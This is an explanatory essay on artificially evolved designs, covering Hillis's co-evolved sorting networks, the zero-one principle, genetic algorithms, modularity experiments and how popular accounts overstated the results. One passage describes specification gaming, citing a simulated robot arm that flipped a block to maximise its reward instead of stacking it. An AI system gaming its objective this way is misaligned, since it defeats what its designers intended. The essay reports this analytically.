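# Evolved designs that nobody could explain: Hillis's sorting networks, Thompson's circuit and the stories told about them

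## How artificial evolution produces designs that people cannot read

Artificial evolution is a way of designing things by computer without first working out how they should function. A program generates many candidate designs, measures how well each one performs, keeps the better ones, and alters and combines them to make new ones. Computer scientists have tried versions of it on engineering problems since the 1950s. Two experiments in the 1990s made the method known well outside the field. Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed recipes for putting numbers in order, and described them in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit in 1996 and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. Popular writers presented both as working designs that nobody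 could explain, and mostly as good news, because evolution could find designs that engineers could not. Writers on AI safety later used such cases as a warning that a search process satisfies the test it is given, which may not be what the test's designer wanted.

Both experiments were closely related to artificial life, a field whose researchers studied lifelike processes by building them in computers and machines. Around 1990 it was easy to write about. Its programs contained populations, parasites, mating and extinction, and they ran fast enough to watch. Hillis reported evolving a million individuals over tens of thousands of generations in a few hours. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) lists arms races between species, immune systems, ant trails and the evolution of cooperation among the subjects researchers had modelled. Researchers also used genetic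 algorithms to design circuits and neural networks. A science writer could cover Darwin, the new parallel computers and the prospect of automatic invention in one story, which was probably most of the attraction.

### A network that sorts four numbers

A comparator, which Hillis calls an exchange, compares the values at two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators that puts any input of a given length in order. It makes the same comparisons every time, whereas an ordinary sorting program can choose its next comparison based on the result of the last one. This fixed sequence makes sorting networks well suited to hardware and to processors that do many things at once.

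The notation (1,2) means the comparator that acts on positions 1 and 2. The sequence (1,2)(3,4)(1,3)(2,4)(2,3) sorts any four numbers, with the smallest on the left. Frăsinaru and Răschip (2017), in *An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem*, draw the same network with (1,3) and (2,4) in the opposite order, which doesn't affect the result because those two comparators share no position.

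On the input 1100, comparators (1,2) and (3,4) change nothing because each compares two equal values. Comparator (1,3) then swaps a 1 that is ahead of a 0, giving 0110. Comparator (2,4) does the same, giving 0011. The last comparator, (2,3), changes nothing because its two values, 0 and 1, are already in order.

The network needs (2,3) to sort the input 0101, even though that comparator looks wasted on that evidence. The first four comparators leave 0101 unchanged, because each compares either two equal values or a 0 ahead of a 1. Comparator (2,3) then swaps the middle pair, which gives the sorted output 0011.

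The full network can be checked without trying every list of numbers, because a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts every sequence. This is called the zero-one principle. Suppose a network fails on some list of numbers, so that its output has a larger number *b* ahead of a smaller number *a*. A comparator responds only to which of two values is larger. If every number in the input that is greater than *a* is replaced with 1 and every other number with 0, no order is reversed, so each comparator leaves the same pattern as if the replacement had come afterwards. The output then has a 1 ahead of a 0, which means that the network also fails on a binary input.

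Four positions allow 2⁴ = 16 binary inputs, and here are all of them.

| Inputs | After the first four comparators | After (2,3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0011, 1100 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

Every entry in the last column is in order, so the network sorts any input correctly. The table also shows that the first four comparators leave four of the sixteen inputs out of order, and the fifth corrects them.

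The principle saves more tests as the network gets larger. *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) uses it to avoid trying every possible ordering of the input. Sixteen positions have about 21 trillion orderings but only 65,536 binary sequences, which a computer can test easily. The number of tests still doubles with each added position, so testing eventually becomes slow.

### The genetic algorithm, step by step

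Checking a network is much easier than finding a good one. There are 7,776 ways to write down five comparators on four positions, according to a formula given by Frăsinaru and Răschip, and a program could try them all. For sixty comparators on sixteen positions, roughly the problem Hillis took on, there are more than 10¹²⁴ ways, so some kind of guided search is unavoidable.

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure that scores a population of candidate designs, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by mutating and recombining them. John Holland first described it in the 1960s and set out its theory in a 1975 book. The four-position network is small enough to show every step, although it can easily be found without evolution.

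The programmer begins with an encoding, a way of writing any candidate as a string of symbols. Here two bits specify a position, so four bits specify a comparator and twenty bits a whole candidate. The program fills its first population with random strings, most of which encode candidates that sort badly.

A fitness function then turns each candidate's measured behaviour into the score that selection acts on. For a sorting network, a natural choice is the share of test inputs it sorts correctly. Hillis liked this measure because it gives partial credit. An all-or-nothing score would rate a network that sorts fifteen inputs the same as one that sorts five, so selection could not favour the better one.

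Selection then determines which candidates contribute to the next generation. Mitchell and Forrest describe several versions, including one that discards the worse half of the population and another that lets candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores.

Crossover joins part of one surviving string to part of another. Suppose the survivors include these two:

- A: (1,2)(3,4)(1,3)(2,4)(1,3), which sorts 12 of the 16 binary inputs
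- B: (1,2)(2,3)(3,4)(1,2)(2,3), which sorts 15 of them and fails only on 1110

Cutting both after the fourth comparator and joining the front of A to the end of B produces (1,2)(3,4)(1,3)(2,4)(2,3), the correct network, which scores 16. Four of its five comparators come from A, the weaker parent.

Mutation makes small random changes to the new strings. Changing a single 1 to a 2 in A's last comparator would have produced the same correct network without crossover. The reverse change makes a correct network fail to sort four inputs. Many mutations do similar harm, and selection removes much of it in the next round.

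The program then scores the new population and repeats the loop, often for thousands of generations. During this loop, no person or part of the program works out why a candidate succeeds.

### What the score leaves out

The last comparator in candidate A, (1,3), never does anything, because by that stage position 1 already holds the smallest value. Deleting it leaves the score at 12. A person drawing the network would remove it, but selection compares only scores, so the useless comparator can survive until a mutation disturbs it.

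Engineers also make a machine's design readable by dividing it into modules, giving each one a job, keeping the connections between them few, and labelling the drawing. None of this changes the finished machine's measured behaviour, so a designer who wants modules or economy has to reward them or build them in. Thompson was not surprised that his own circuit lacked modules, because his encoding had no bias towards them.

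Experimental evidence on this point comes from later and somewhat different systems. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks to judge whether an eight-pixel picture contained an object in both its left half and its right half. The task splits in two, so an engineer would build a detector for each half and something to combine them. In fifty runs, selection acted on performance alone, and in another fifty it also favoured shorter connections. After 25,000 generations, the left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs that favoured shorter connections and in none of the others.

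The cost made the networks tidier without making them less accurate. The median network evolved under it was perfect, while the median network evolved for performance alone was right 98% of the time. Clune and colleagues also mapped the possible designs and found many tangled networks with perfect scores, which helps explain why selecting for performance alone never pushed the search towards the tidy ones.

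Logic circuits give a similar result. *Facilitated Variation* (2008) describes circuits that a standard genetic algorithm evolved from a single type of gate, scoring each circuit by its fraction of correct outputs. The circuits were not modular, although their task could be divided into parts. A small circuit can also be hard to read. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) describes an evolved circuit with eleven gates, the fewest that could do its task, that still had no modular structure.

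A non-modular design can still be understood if it is small. A patient student could trace every gate in a circuit of eleven. But no part of such a design has a separate function, so the reader must understand the whole at once, and that quickly gets harder as designs grow.

### Logic gates are made of transistors

Thompson's experiment used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections are set by bits loaded into its memory. His chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. Some of the bits choose the function, and others choose where the signals go. Loading new bits turns the same chip into a different circuit.

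This makes an FPGA convenient for a genetic algorithm, since the configuration bits can serve directly as the encoded design. On the XC6216, no arrangement of the cells can damage the chip, so a program can load random strings and test the resulting circuits.

Engineers normally think of such a chip as handling 0s and 1s, but the silicon carries voltages, which vary continuously. *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, illustrates the difference with a chain of simple blocks that copy or invert a signal. Each block adds a slight error, which the next block processes as part of the signal, so a picture sent down the chain comes out blurred.

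Engineers solve this problem with a convention. On a 5-volt chip, for example, they might agree to read anything below 1.5 volts as 0 and anything above 3.5 volts as 1. The range between is a forbidden zone, in which a component's behaviour is unspecified. Outputs have to meet stricter limits than inputs, so that a little noise on the wire does not push a good signal into the zone. Each component also has a specified maximum delay, within which its output must settle.

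Designers also restrict how components connect. In the simplest kind of digital circuit, no signal may loop back to a component it has already passed through. Circuits with memory need loops, and designers usually control them with a clock, a regular pulse that lets signals feed back only at fixed instants, after the gates have had time to settle. An engineer who follows all these rules can work out what a circuit does using logic alone, without considering how the transistors behave.

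But an FPGA does not enforce these rules. Its gates are amplifiers, small groups of transistors with such high gain that their outputs usually swing fully high or fully low. If they are wired into loops with no clock, they may oscillate or hover between high and low, and the exact delays, the temperature and the quirks of the individual chip can affect their behaviour. When circuits are scored on a real chip, as Thompson's were, any of these effects can contribute to the score.

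Thompson explained that human designers avoid circuits like these because working them out on paper would require equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in the device. Instead, they break the system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at higher levels. People can read human designs largely because the designers had to reason about them before building them. A genetic algorithm tries out candidate designs without having to reason about them first.

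### Explained, verified, intended

"Nobody understands it" can cover several different complaints about a design, and the stories about Hillis and Thompson often run them together. It helps to ask three questions separately:

1. Is its mechanism explained? Can someone say how the parts produce the result?
2. Is its behaviour verified? Does anyone know what it will do outside the tests it has passed?
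3. Is its solution the intended one? Is this what the designer wanted, or only what the score rewarded?

Whether a network sorts correctly, whether it appears to do so in tests and whether people can explain it are separate questions. Without the comparison (2,3), the four-position network is still fully explained, but it no longer sorts every input. If it were tested on four different binary inputs picked at random, it would still get full marks about 27% of the time, because the sample would miss all four of the inputs it fails on. Conversely, a sixteen-position network that nobody can explain can be trusted completely as a sorter once it has correctly sorted all 65,536 possible binary inputs.

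No such theorem exists for a circuit that depends on the physics of its chip. Tests of such a circuit would have to cover every temperature, supply voltage, copy of the chip and running time, so a good explanation may be the only way to predict how it will behave in untested conditions.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

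Nothing about that robot is mysterious, and it may well flip the block every time. Its only failure is that it doesn't do what its designers intended. Successful solutions can be surprising too. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, at the other. Move 37 astonished experts and was just what AlphaGo's builders hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution.

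Sorting networks are unusually hard to game in this way. A comparator can only rearrange the values it receives, so a network cannot pass a test by discarding its input or outputting values it was not given. A network that passes every binary test sorts correctly, as its designer intended.

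## Danny Hillis's evolved sorting networks, 1990

Danny Hillis worked at Thinking Machines, the company that made the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 65,536 processors. He wanted to show that simulated evolution could solve a practical problem, and he chose the search for small sorting networks with sixteen inputs, which he said had "a long history of successive surprises".

In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a general method for building sorting networks. It used 65 comparators for sixteen inputs, and they suspected that this was the fewest possible. Two years later Batcher found a network with 63, and Floyd and Knuth found the same one independently. Many people thought 63 was the minimum until Shapiro found a network with 62 in 1969. Later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis began.

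### Two copies of every comparator

A program searching for small networks could start with networks that work and try to shorten them, or start with short networks and try to make them work. Hillis rejected the first approach because almost any random change to a working network breaks it. The drawback of the second is that a short network that nearly works can be hard to repair directly. It may be easier to find a slightly longer network that works and then trim it.

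He dealt with this by giving each candidate two copies of its genetic material, as most animals have. Each candidate had 15 pairs of chromosomes, and each chromosome was a string of 32 bits that specified four comparators, so there were 60 sites with two copies of each. If the two copies of a site specified the same comparator, it went into the network once, and if they specified different ones, both went in. A network therefore had between 60 and 120 comparators, depending on how many sites had copies that differed.

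If one copy has (3,7) at some site and the other has (3,8), the network makes both comparisons, so a new comparator can be tested without removing the old one.

Hillis chose 60 sites so that a candidate with two identical copies would be the same size as Green's network. His program therefore could not produce a list of fewer than 60 comparators, and it could at best tie with Green unless some of the 60 turned out to do nothing.

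The population had 65,536 members, the same as the number of processors in the machine and the number of possible binary inputs to a sixteen-position network. They were arranged on a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges joined up. In each generation, the program scored every network by the share of a random sample of inputs it sorted correctly, then discarded the worse half. It made a single-copy version of each survivor's genes by joining the front of one chromosome in each pair to the back of the other at a random point. It also mutated the genes at a rate of one per thousand sites.

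Survivors mated with their neighbors on the grid, and their offspring replaced them. Hillis had found that this worked better than pairing candidates at random, because different parts of the grid could develop different designs.

The score didn't reward short networks, but the successful ones tended to be short because of how comparators were inherited. If a network had two different comparators at one site and needed both to sort correctly, it could pass on only one, and a child that inherited the same one from both parents lacked the other. Such children often sorted badly, so over the generations the networks that did well mostly had the same comparator in both copies of a site, which made them shorter.

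### Why the first runs stopped at 65

Hillis ran this version for up to 5,000 generations. Typically one good solution, or a few equally good ones, appeared fairly early and spread through most of the population. When there were several, each took over its own area of the grid, and crosses between networks from neighbouring areas produced offspring that did not work. The population then usually stopped improving. The best network had 65 comparators, the same number as the network produced by Bose and Nelson's method in 1962.

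He identified two causes. One was the familiar problem of local optima. Once the population had settled on a reasonable design, every small change made it worse, so selection removed the changes that might eventually have led to a better one.

The other problem was that the tests had become too easy. After the first few generations, nearly all the surviving networks sorted nearly all the test inputs, so their scores barely differed. A network that fails on one input in a thousand will pass twenty random tests about 98% of the time, so it usually scores the same as a perfect one. Picking harder tests in advance would not have solved this, because which tests were hard depended on which networks had evolved, and that varied across the grid.

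### Test cases that evolve

Hillis tried three remedies: changing the tests over time, using different tests in different places, and letting the tests evolve. He describes only the last in detail, because it gave the most interesting results.

Hillis put a second population on the same grid, made up of groups of 10 to 20 test cases. He called these groups parasites and the networks their hosts. Each network had to sort the test cases in the parasite at its grid point. The network was scored on how many it sorted correctly, and the parasite on how many the network got wrong. Both populations then went through selection, recombination and mutation.

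Suppose a network with a small flaw spreads across one region of the grid. A parasite containing an input that the network can't sort will do well against almost every network nearby, so it spreads too. The flawed network's scores fall, and variants without the flaw replace it and do well until parasites appear that exploit some other weakness. Hillis describes the result as successive waves of epidemic and immunity.

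This helped with both problems. An imperfect design could not dominate the population for long, because the more common it became, the more parasites gained by defeating it. The tests also stayed difficult, so each generation needed only a few and took less computing time. The idea had a basis in biology, where W. D. Hamilton had argued that co-evolution with parasites can generate genetic diversity in their hosts.

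Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. Runs with parasites showed no sign of this after tens of thousands, and Hillis reported that they gave consistently better and faster results. The best network from these runs had 61 comparators, fewer than Batcher's 63 and Shapiro's 62 but one more than Green's 60.

### How much of the network evolved

Most of the best known sixteen-input networks begin with the same 32 comparators, which people had found. Hillis gave those 32 to every member of the first population and filled the remaining sites at random. He describes this as the starting state, so mutation could presumably still alter those comparators. If the final network kept all 32, evolution found the other 29 of its 61 comparators.

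Green's network does much of its sorting in the opening, which consists of four rounds of eight comparators that compare positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 places apart. The four-position network described earlier starts the same way, and its first four comparators reduce the sixteen binary inputs to six patterns, only one of which is out of order. With sixteen positions, the 32 opening comparators reduce 65,536 binary inputs to 168 patterns. Seventeen of those are in order, so the rest of the network has to sort the other 151.

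The head start also made the search much smaller. There are about 10⁵⁸ ways to write down the 28 comparators that complete Green's network, compared with more than 10¹²⁴ for all sixty. That is still far too many to try one by one, and finding a completion with 29 was a real achievement for a random search guided by scores. But the search did not invent a sorting network from scratch, and its result used one more comparator than the network Green had designed by hand 21 years earlier.

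### A network that anyone can check

A network that sorts every test case in a parasite may still have a flaw that no nearby parasite tests for. Running the network on all 65,536 binary inputs shows whether it is correct. For a network of 61 comparators, this takes about four million comparisons, which a modern computer can do in a fraction of a second.

Hillis points out that such exhaustive testing is possible, although he does not report doing it on the 61-comparator network. He printed a diagram of the network, so any reader can copy out the comparators and run the test without knowing why each one is where it is.

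Hillis does not say in his 1990 paper whether the network was hard to understand. He was studying how to make simulated evolution search more efficiently, and he judged the network by its size. The idea that people could not understand the evolved programs came later, in his own remarks and in popular accounts.

Hillis also leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the method, including the number of runs, how often they reached 61, and how the other results were distributed. He gives no results for his other two remedies, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from evolving the tests and how much would have come from just changing them. The runs with parasites also seem to have gone on longer, although runs that had already stalled might not have gained much from extra time. Hillis called the results preliminary. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the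 field of co-evolutionary computing*, credits him as the first to use co-evolution in this way but complains that the paper lacks proper measurements and that its judgements seem "rather intuitive and loose".

### When evolving the tests helps

Later researchers supplied some of the missing comparisons. For *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell ran each version of their experiment 100 times. Instead of sorting networks, they evolved rules for a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of the three neighbours on each side. A good rule turns the whole ring to 1s if most cells started as 1s, and to 0s if most started as 0s. This is difficult because no cell has information about the whole ring.

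In one version, the starting patterns used as tests evolved along with the rules. In the other, the program generated new random patterns in every generation, so the tests changed in both versions. Runs with evolving tests found a rule of the most sophisticated type in 86 of 100 cases, while runs with random tests found one in 2.

Pagie and Mitchell also found much of the reason. Most of the unsuccessful runs ended with rules that spread any sufficiently long block of identical digits around the ring. These rules classify between 55% and 72% of difficult random patterns correctly, because a long block of 1s is weak evidence that most of the cells are 1s. The evolving tests came to include patterns with a long block of the minority digit, which these rules get wrong. To see how much such patterns mattered, they ran a third version, in which the proportion of 1s in a test could evolve but their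 arrangement was random. The number of successful runs fell to 23.

In the version that allowed the traps, the best sophisticated rules were right 76% of the time on average, compared with 80% in the version that did not. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the first group had adapted to unusual tests and so did worse on ordinary ones. Sorting networks are easier to protect against this, because a final check on every binary input will expose any network that works only against its parasites. Nobody can check every starting pattern for a ring of 149 cells, because there are 2¹⁴⁹ of them.

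Evolving the tests doesn't always work. Earlier co-evolution experiments on this problem had often got stuck in a cycle, in which the tests swung between mostly 0s and mostly 1s, the rules swung between always answering 0 and always answering 1, and neither population improved. Pagie and Mitchell avoided this partly by adjusting the scores to favour tests that were easier to classify, which restrained their parasites more than Hillis's.

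Co-evolution can also fail when one side becomes too strong. If every network fails every test, all the networks have the same score and selection cannot favor any of them. Cartlidge and Bullock call this disengagement in *Learning lessons from the common cold*. To counter it, they made the parasites milder by giving the highest score to a parasite whose host still succeeded a quarter of the time.

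Cartlidge and Bullock tested milder parasites on thirteen-input sorting networks, with 30 runs for each condition. Milder parasites led to clearly better networks when each population had only 25 members, but the advantage shrank as the populations grew to 50 and then 100. They considered this suggestive but not conclusive evidence that disengagement was the cause. Hillis's populations were hundreds of times larger, so disengagement was probably less of a problem for him. Cartlidge and Bullock also misreport two numbers given in Hillis's paper, listing his best result without parasites as 64 instead of 65 and dating Green's network to 1960 instead of 1969.

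Casas describes Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame", which stores the best parasite from each generation and tests new hosts against the stored parasites. This makes a population less likely to lose an ability it once had. However, Nolfi and Floreano, who co-evolved predator and prey robots, warned that an archive of old opponents can gradually weaken the pressure to deal with current ones.

### Evolved networks that did set records

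A few years after Hillis's paper, Hugues Juille used evolutionary methods to find thirteen-input networks with 45 comparators, fewer than any known before. For every other size from nine to sixteen inputs, the best known networks at that time were human designs. Juille's result is therefore better evidence than Hillis's that artificial evolution could outdo engineers at this task. Cartlidge and Bullock attribute it to a co-evolutionary algorithm, although Juille's thesis describes two techniques, one of which applies evolutionary sampling to searching trees of possible designs.

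Researchers soon evolved sorting networks with the kind of chip that Thompson was using. In *Evolving Sorting Networks using Genetic Programming and Rapidly Reconfigurable Field-Programmable Gate Arrays*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997) applied genetic programming, a form of artificial evolution in which the candidates are computer programs.

People had mostly built networks for more than sixteen inputs by merging smaller ones, which left more room for improvement. Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, used the symmetry of the sorting problem to break it into parts, and combined this with evolutionary search to handle larger networks than before. Bert Dobbelaere, in *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, improved on several of their results with a search program called SorterHunter. Dobbelaere's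 network for 21 inputs, for example, has 99 comparators, compared with their 102. In the April 2025 version of Dobbelaere's list, SorterHunter holds the record for the fewest comparators at every size from 18 to 29 inputs.

Green's network of 60 comparators is still the smallest known for sixteen inputs, though SorterHunter has matched its size. Nobody has proved that 60 is the minimum, and the best lower bound on Dobbelaere's list is 57. The list also includes a faster network, which uses 61 comparators but finishes in nine rounds instead of ten. For thirteen inputs, the smallest known network still has 45 comparators, and the lower bound is 44.

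Improving on the best known sorting networks is still hard, even with the newest search programs. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a run in which AI agents chose the 31-input problem themselves, wrote a program to check solutions, and tried to beat the 180 comparators on Dobbelaere's list, but only matched that number. The zero-one principle can still be used to verify a network of that size, but the check covers about 2.1 billion binary inputs.

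Some evolved networks contain structure that people can recognise. Dobbelaere noticed that the last three rounds of SorterHunter's 60-comparator network were identical to the last three in Green's, although the program had found them independently. In an evolved 30-input network, the last four rounds mostly compare positions 15, 7, 3 and 1 places apart, at regular intervals. This pattern is typical of the pairwise sorting networks that Ian Parberry described in 1992.

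## How writers presented the sorting networks, 1992 to 2000

Hillis's paper was seven pages long and appeared in a physics journal. Most people who heard about his sorting networks probably did so through science writers or, later, Hillis's own popular accounts. Levy (1992) described the new field for general readers in *Artificial Life*, and talked to Hillis among other researchers. That August, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, *Virtual 'Life' Evolves in the Lab*, reported that after thousands of generations some evolved programs "work better than those devised by humans".

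Whether evolved programs were better than human ones depended on which humans they were compared with. Tom Ray, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Delaware, had written an 80-byte program that copied itself, which was the shortest he could manage. He thought artificial evolution might get it down to 75. He told Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired* magazine, for *Out of Control* (1994), that he left the system running overnight and found a self-copying program of 22 bytes in the morning. That program improved on one man's work, while Hillis's networks were measured against the best results from decades of work on the same problem and had not beaten Green's.

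### Kelly's version and Hillis's paper

Kelly nevertheless writes in *Out of Control* that Hillis, like Ray, found that evolution can "surpass ordinary human skills". Kelly's account of the sorting experiment differs from Hillis's paper in several places.

| | *Out of Control* | Hillis's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | Random sequences of instructions | 32 comparators that people had found, with the remaining sites filled at random |
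| Task | Sorting "a long string of numbers" | Sorting 16 values |
| Selection | Only the shortest sorting programs reproduced | The half of the population that sorted the most test inputs reproduced |
| Result without parasites | Nearly as short as the best human programs, after ten thousand generations | 65 comparators against a record of 60, in runs of up to 5,000 generations |
| Evolving tests | Tests became more complicated to resist sorting | Tests spread if the networks near them failed to sort them |
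| Result with parasites | "only a step short" of the shortest known | 61 comparators, one more than the record |

Kelly got the final result right. His word "ordinary" is also partly defensible, since 61 comparators is fewer than Batcher and Shapiro had managed, and most programmers would not get close to any of these numbers. But a reader could easily conclude from the passage that evolution had beaten the experts.

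The mistake about selection misrepresents how the experiment worked. If only the shortest candidates had reproduced, the population would have filled with short networks that couldn't sort, unless every candidate could already sort. Hillis instead limited the networks' length and selected for sorting.

Kelly's description of a random start also leaves out how much people contributed to the result, which he credits to "blind dumb evolution". Hillis gave his population more than half the comparators of a record network and chose the minimum length to match that record, so the search was blind only in choosing the remaining comparators.

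Calling the result a "program" is fair because, as Hillis says, programmers usually implement sorting networks as programs. But the word suggests something that can handle a list of any length and make decisions along the way. Hillis's result was a fixed sequence of 61 comparisons on sixteen values. The difference in scale matters because Kelly goes on to discuss programs with millions of lines.

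### "I'm unable to tell you how it works"

Kelly calls the best evolved sorter ingenious and useful, and he doesn't describe the sorters as impossible to understand. In a chapter for John Brockman's 1995 book *The Third Culture*, Hillis said that he could not explain one of them.

In the online edition of *Close To The Singularity*, Hillis (1996) describes how he would evolve a program to put words in alphabetical order. He would have the computer generate a hundred million random sequences of instructions, save the 10 percent that did best, let them exchange subroutines, and repeat this for many generations. The result would be "absolutely perfect at alphabetizing" and more efficient than anything he could have written. He calls it "an obscure, weird program" and says that if he looked at it, he would be unable to say how it worked.

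This account is hard to reconcile with the 1990 experiment. Hillis had kept the best half of his population, not the best tenth, and had started with 32 known comparators, while in the chapter he says his programs evolved "from nothing". He may have simplified the story for general readers or had other experiments in mind. The chapter doesn't list the program or give its length, so a reader can't tell whether the program Hillis found so obscure was the 61-comparator network, and can't try to explain it.

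Hillis also changed his standard of comparison. In the paper, he compared his network with the best one in the literature and reported that it needed one more exchange. In the chapter, he compared the program with what he could write himself, and by that standard it was clearly better.

Hillis made the same admission about his evolved sorters in his 1998 book *The Pattern on the Stone*, and again in *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in October 2016. In the interview, he says that he could see all the lines of code but "couldn't explain how they worked", and that he couldn't tell a story about why that sequence of instructions should sort numbers perfectly.

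The four-position network described earlier gives an example of such a story. Its first two comparators, (1,2) and (3,4), put each pair in order. Comparator (1,3) then compares the smaller members of the two pairs, so the smallest value ends up in position 1. Comparator (2,4) compares the larger members and puts the largest value in position 4. Only the two middle values can still be out of order, and (2,3) fixes them. These few sentences show that the network sorts every possible input, without anyone having to test one.

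Hillis had no argument of this kind for his evolved programs. Anyone with the diagram of a sorting network can follow an input through it and see why each swap happens, but Hillis lacked a short reason why every input comes out sorted. The only evidence that such a reason was hard to find is his own account. Neither the chapter nor the interview mentions anyone else looking for one, so they support the claim that he couldn't explain the programs, but not the stronger claim that nobody could.

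By 2016 Hillis had come to suspect, partly from his sorting networks, that people might be able to understand mostly things that are simple, engineered or social, because they understand things by turning them into stories about causes and effects. As an example, he told Web of Stories that biologists still can't explain how the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* works, although it has only a few hundred nerve cells and they know every cell and how the cells connect.

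But by 2016 Hillis no longer thought of evolution as the opposite of engineering. In the 1995 chapter, he argued that engineers must divide a complicated machine into boxes with standard connections, and that the brain is probably not so neatly divided. In the 2016 interview, he says that nature works "much more like an engineer", developing modules that interact in limited ways, so that one can improve without disturbing another. If that is right, evolved designs don't have to be hard to understand, and his sorters may have been obscure more because of how he evolved them than because they were evolved at all.

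### Koza's spiral formula

In *Out of Control*, Kelly does print an evolved formula that he calls incomprehensible. It came from John Koza, the Stanford computer scientist who developed genetic programming. According to Kelly, Koza wanted a formula that could identify which of two intertwined spirals each of about 200 points lay on. He started with 10,000 random formulas, left the system running while he went on holiday, and came back to one that got every point right.

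The formula is a mess. It is built from sines, basic arithmetic and a conditional that compares two values and chooses between two others. Near the beginning it tests whether *y* + *y* is no greater than *x* + *y*, which is a longer way of testing whether *y* is no greater than *x*. It divides *y* by itself twice. In five places it adds −0.125 and −0.16 to get a number close to −0.285.

A patient reader can simplify these oddities one at a time. Just after calling the formula incomprehensible, Kelly says that Koza eventually traced its ancestors and figured out how it worked.

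Kelly also explains that the formulas were messy because nothing in Koza's system favoured simple ones. When Koza tried rewarding simplicity from the start of a run, he got formulas that were simple but mediocre or poor. He had some evidence that it was better to find a working formula first and shorten it afterwards. He still thought simplicity was overrated and called it a "human esthetic". Kelly supports this view with the example of the crayfish, whose escape reflex uses a nerve circuit that seems to contain superfluous loops.

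Nearly twenty years later, Clune and colleagues penalized connections in the networks they evolved, and the networks became tidier without becoming less accurate. So the performance lost by making a design readable seems to vary with the problem and with how the experimenter rewards the design.

A simple formula is also easier to check, which Koza's remark leaves out. His system selected formulas by how well they classified about 200 points, and it's hard to tell from the winning formula whether it would correctly classify other points on the same spirals. Kelly says a student could write an elegant one-line equation for the two spirals. Someone reading that equation could see that it held all the way along them.

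Karl Sims, who bred computer images, told Kelly that evolution was a practical tool, attractive partly because it allowed people to explore procedures "without having to understand them". That is sensible for images, because the person choosing can see the whole result and reject it if it's ugly, without needing to know anything about the equation that drew it.

### Flying on evolved software

Hillis wanted to use evolution for things that are harder to inspect. He told Kelly about a system that would evolve software to steer an aircraft while small parasitic programs tried to crash it. Programmers could then spend less time writing and checking code and more time making better parasites. The software would face thousands of full-time adversaries as it evolved, and whatever survived would have been, in his words, "tested ruthlessly". He said he would rather fly on a plane running software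 evolved this way than on one running software he had written himself.

He had good reason to distrust handwritten code. Kelly writes that the program for routing long-distance calls had about two million lines, and that three faulty lines caused a series of telephone failures in the summer of 1990. Programmers tend to test for mistakes they can imagine, and evolving tests can find others. The sorting experiment gave some evidence of this, because networks evolved against parasites were better than networks evolved against random tests.

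However, an evolved sorting network can be tested completely, unlike an aircraft. In his chapter for Brockman, Hillis asks how he knows that an evolved program will work, and for sorting he answers, "I test it". A sixteen-position network has only 65,536 binary inputs, so a test can cover them all.

A flight program that reads ten sensors, each supplying a 16-bit number, could receive any of 2¹⁶⁰ sets of readings at a given instant, or about 10⁴⁸. The right response may also depend on the readings from a minute ago, and no zero-one principle reduces the number of cases. Nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them, so passengers would be relying on the parasites to have exposed the program's faults.

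How much a test with parasites proves depends on what the parasites can try. In the sorting experiment, a parasite could contain any input, so the parasites could have exposed any flaw, even if they happened to miss some. Parasites testing an aircraft design would still be limited by the programmer's imagination, which they were supposed to replace. They could only create conditions that someone had programmed into the simulator, so if nobody had modelled ice forming on an airspeed sensor, no parasite could use it. They would also get credit only for failures that the program could recognise. A flight that landed safely but ruined an engine would count as a success unless someone had thought to measure engine wear.

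Surviving parasites doesn't show how often the software would fail, either. Random tests allow a rough estimate. If a program gets through three billion randomly chosen flight hours without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a billion hours, provided the simulated hours are like real ones. Evolving tests are better at finding faults, but because they aren't a random sample, passing them gives no such estimate of how rare the remaining faults are.

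Hillis could fairly reply that handwritten flight software can't be tested exhaustively either, and that he was only comparing the evolved program with his own. But engineers can read handwritten code and reason about conditions they haven't tested, which they can't do with a program that nobody understands. They could instead write the software by hand, evolve parasites to attack it, and fix any failures that result. That would keep the advantage Hillis describes and leave the code readable. His argument therefore supports evolving the tests much more strongly than it supports evolving the software.

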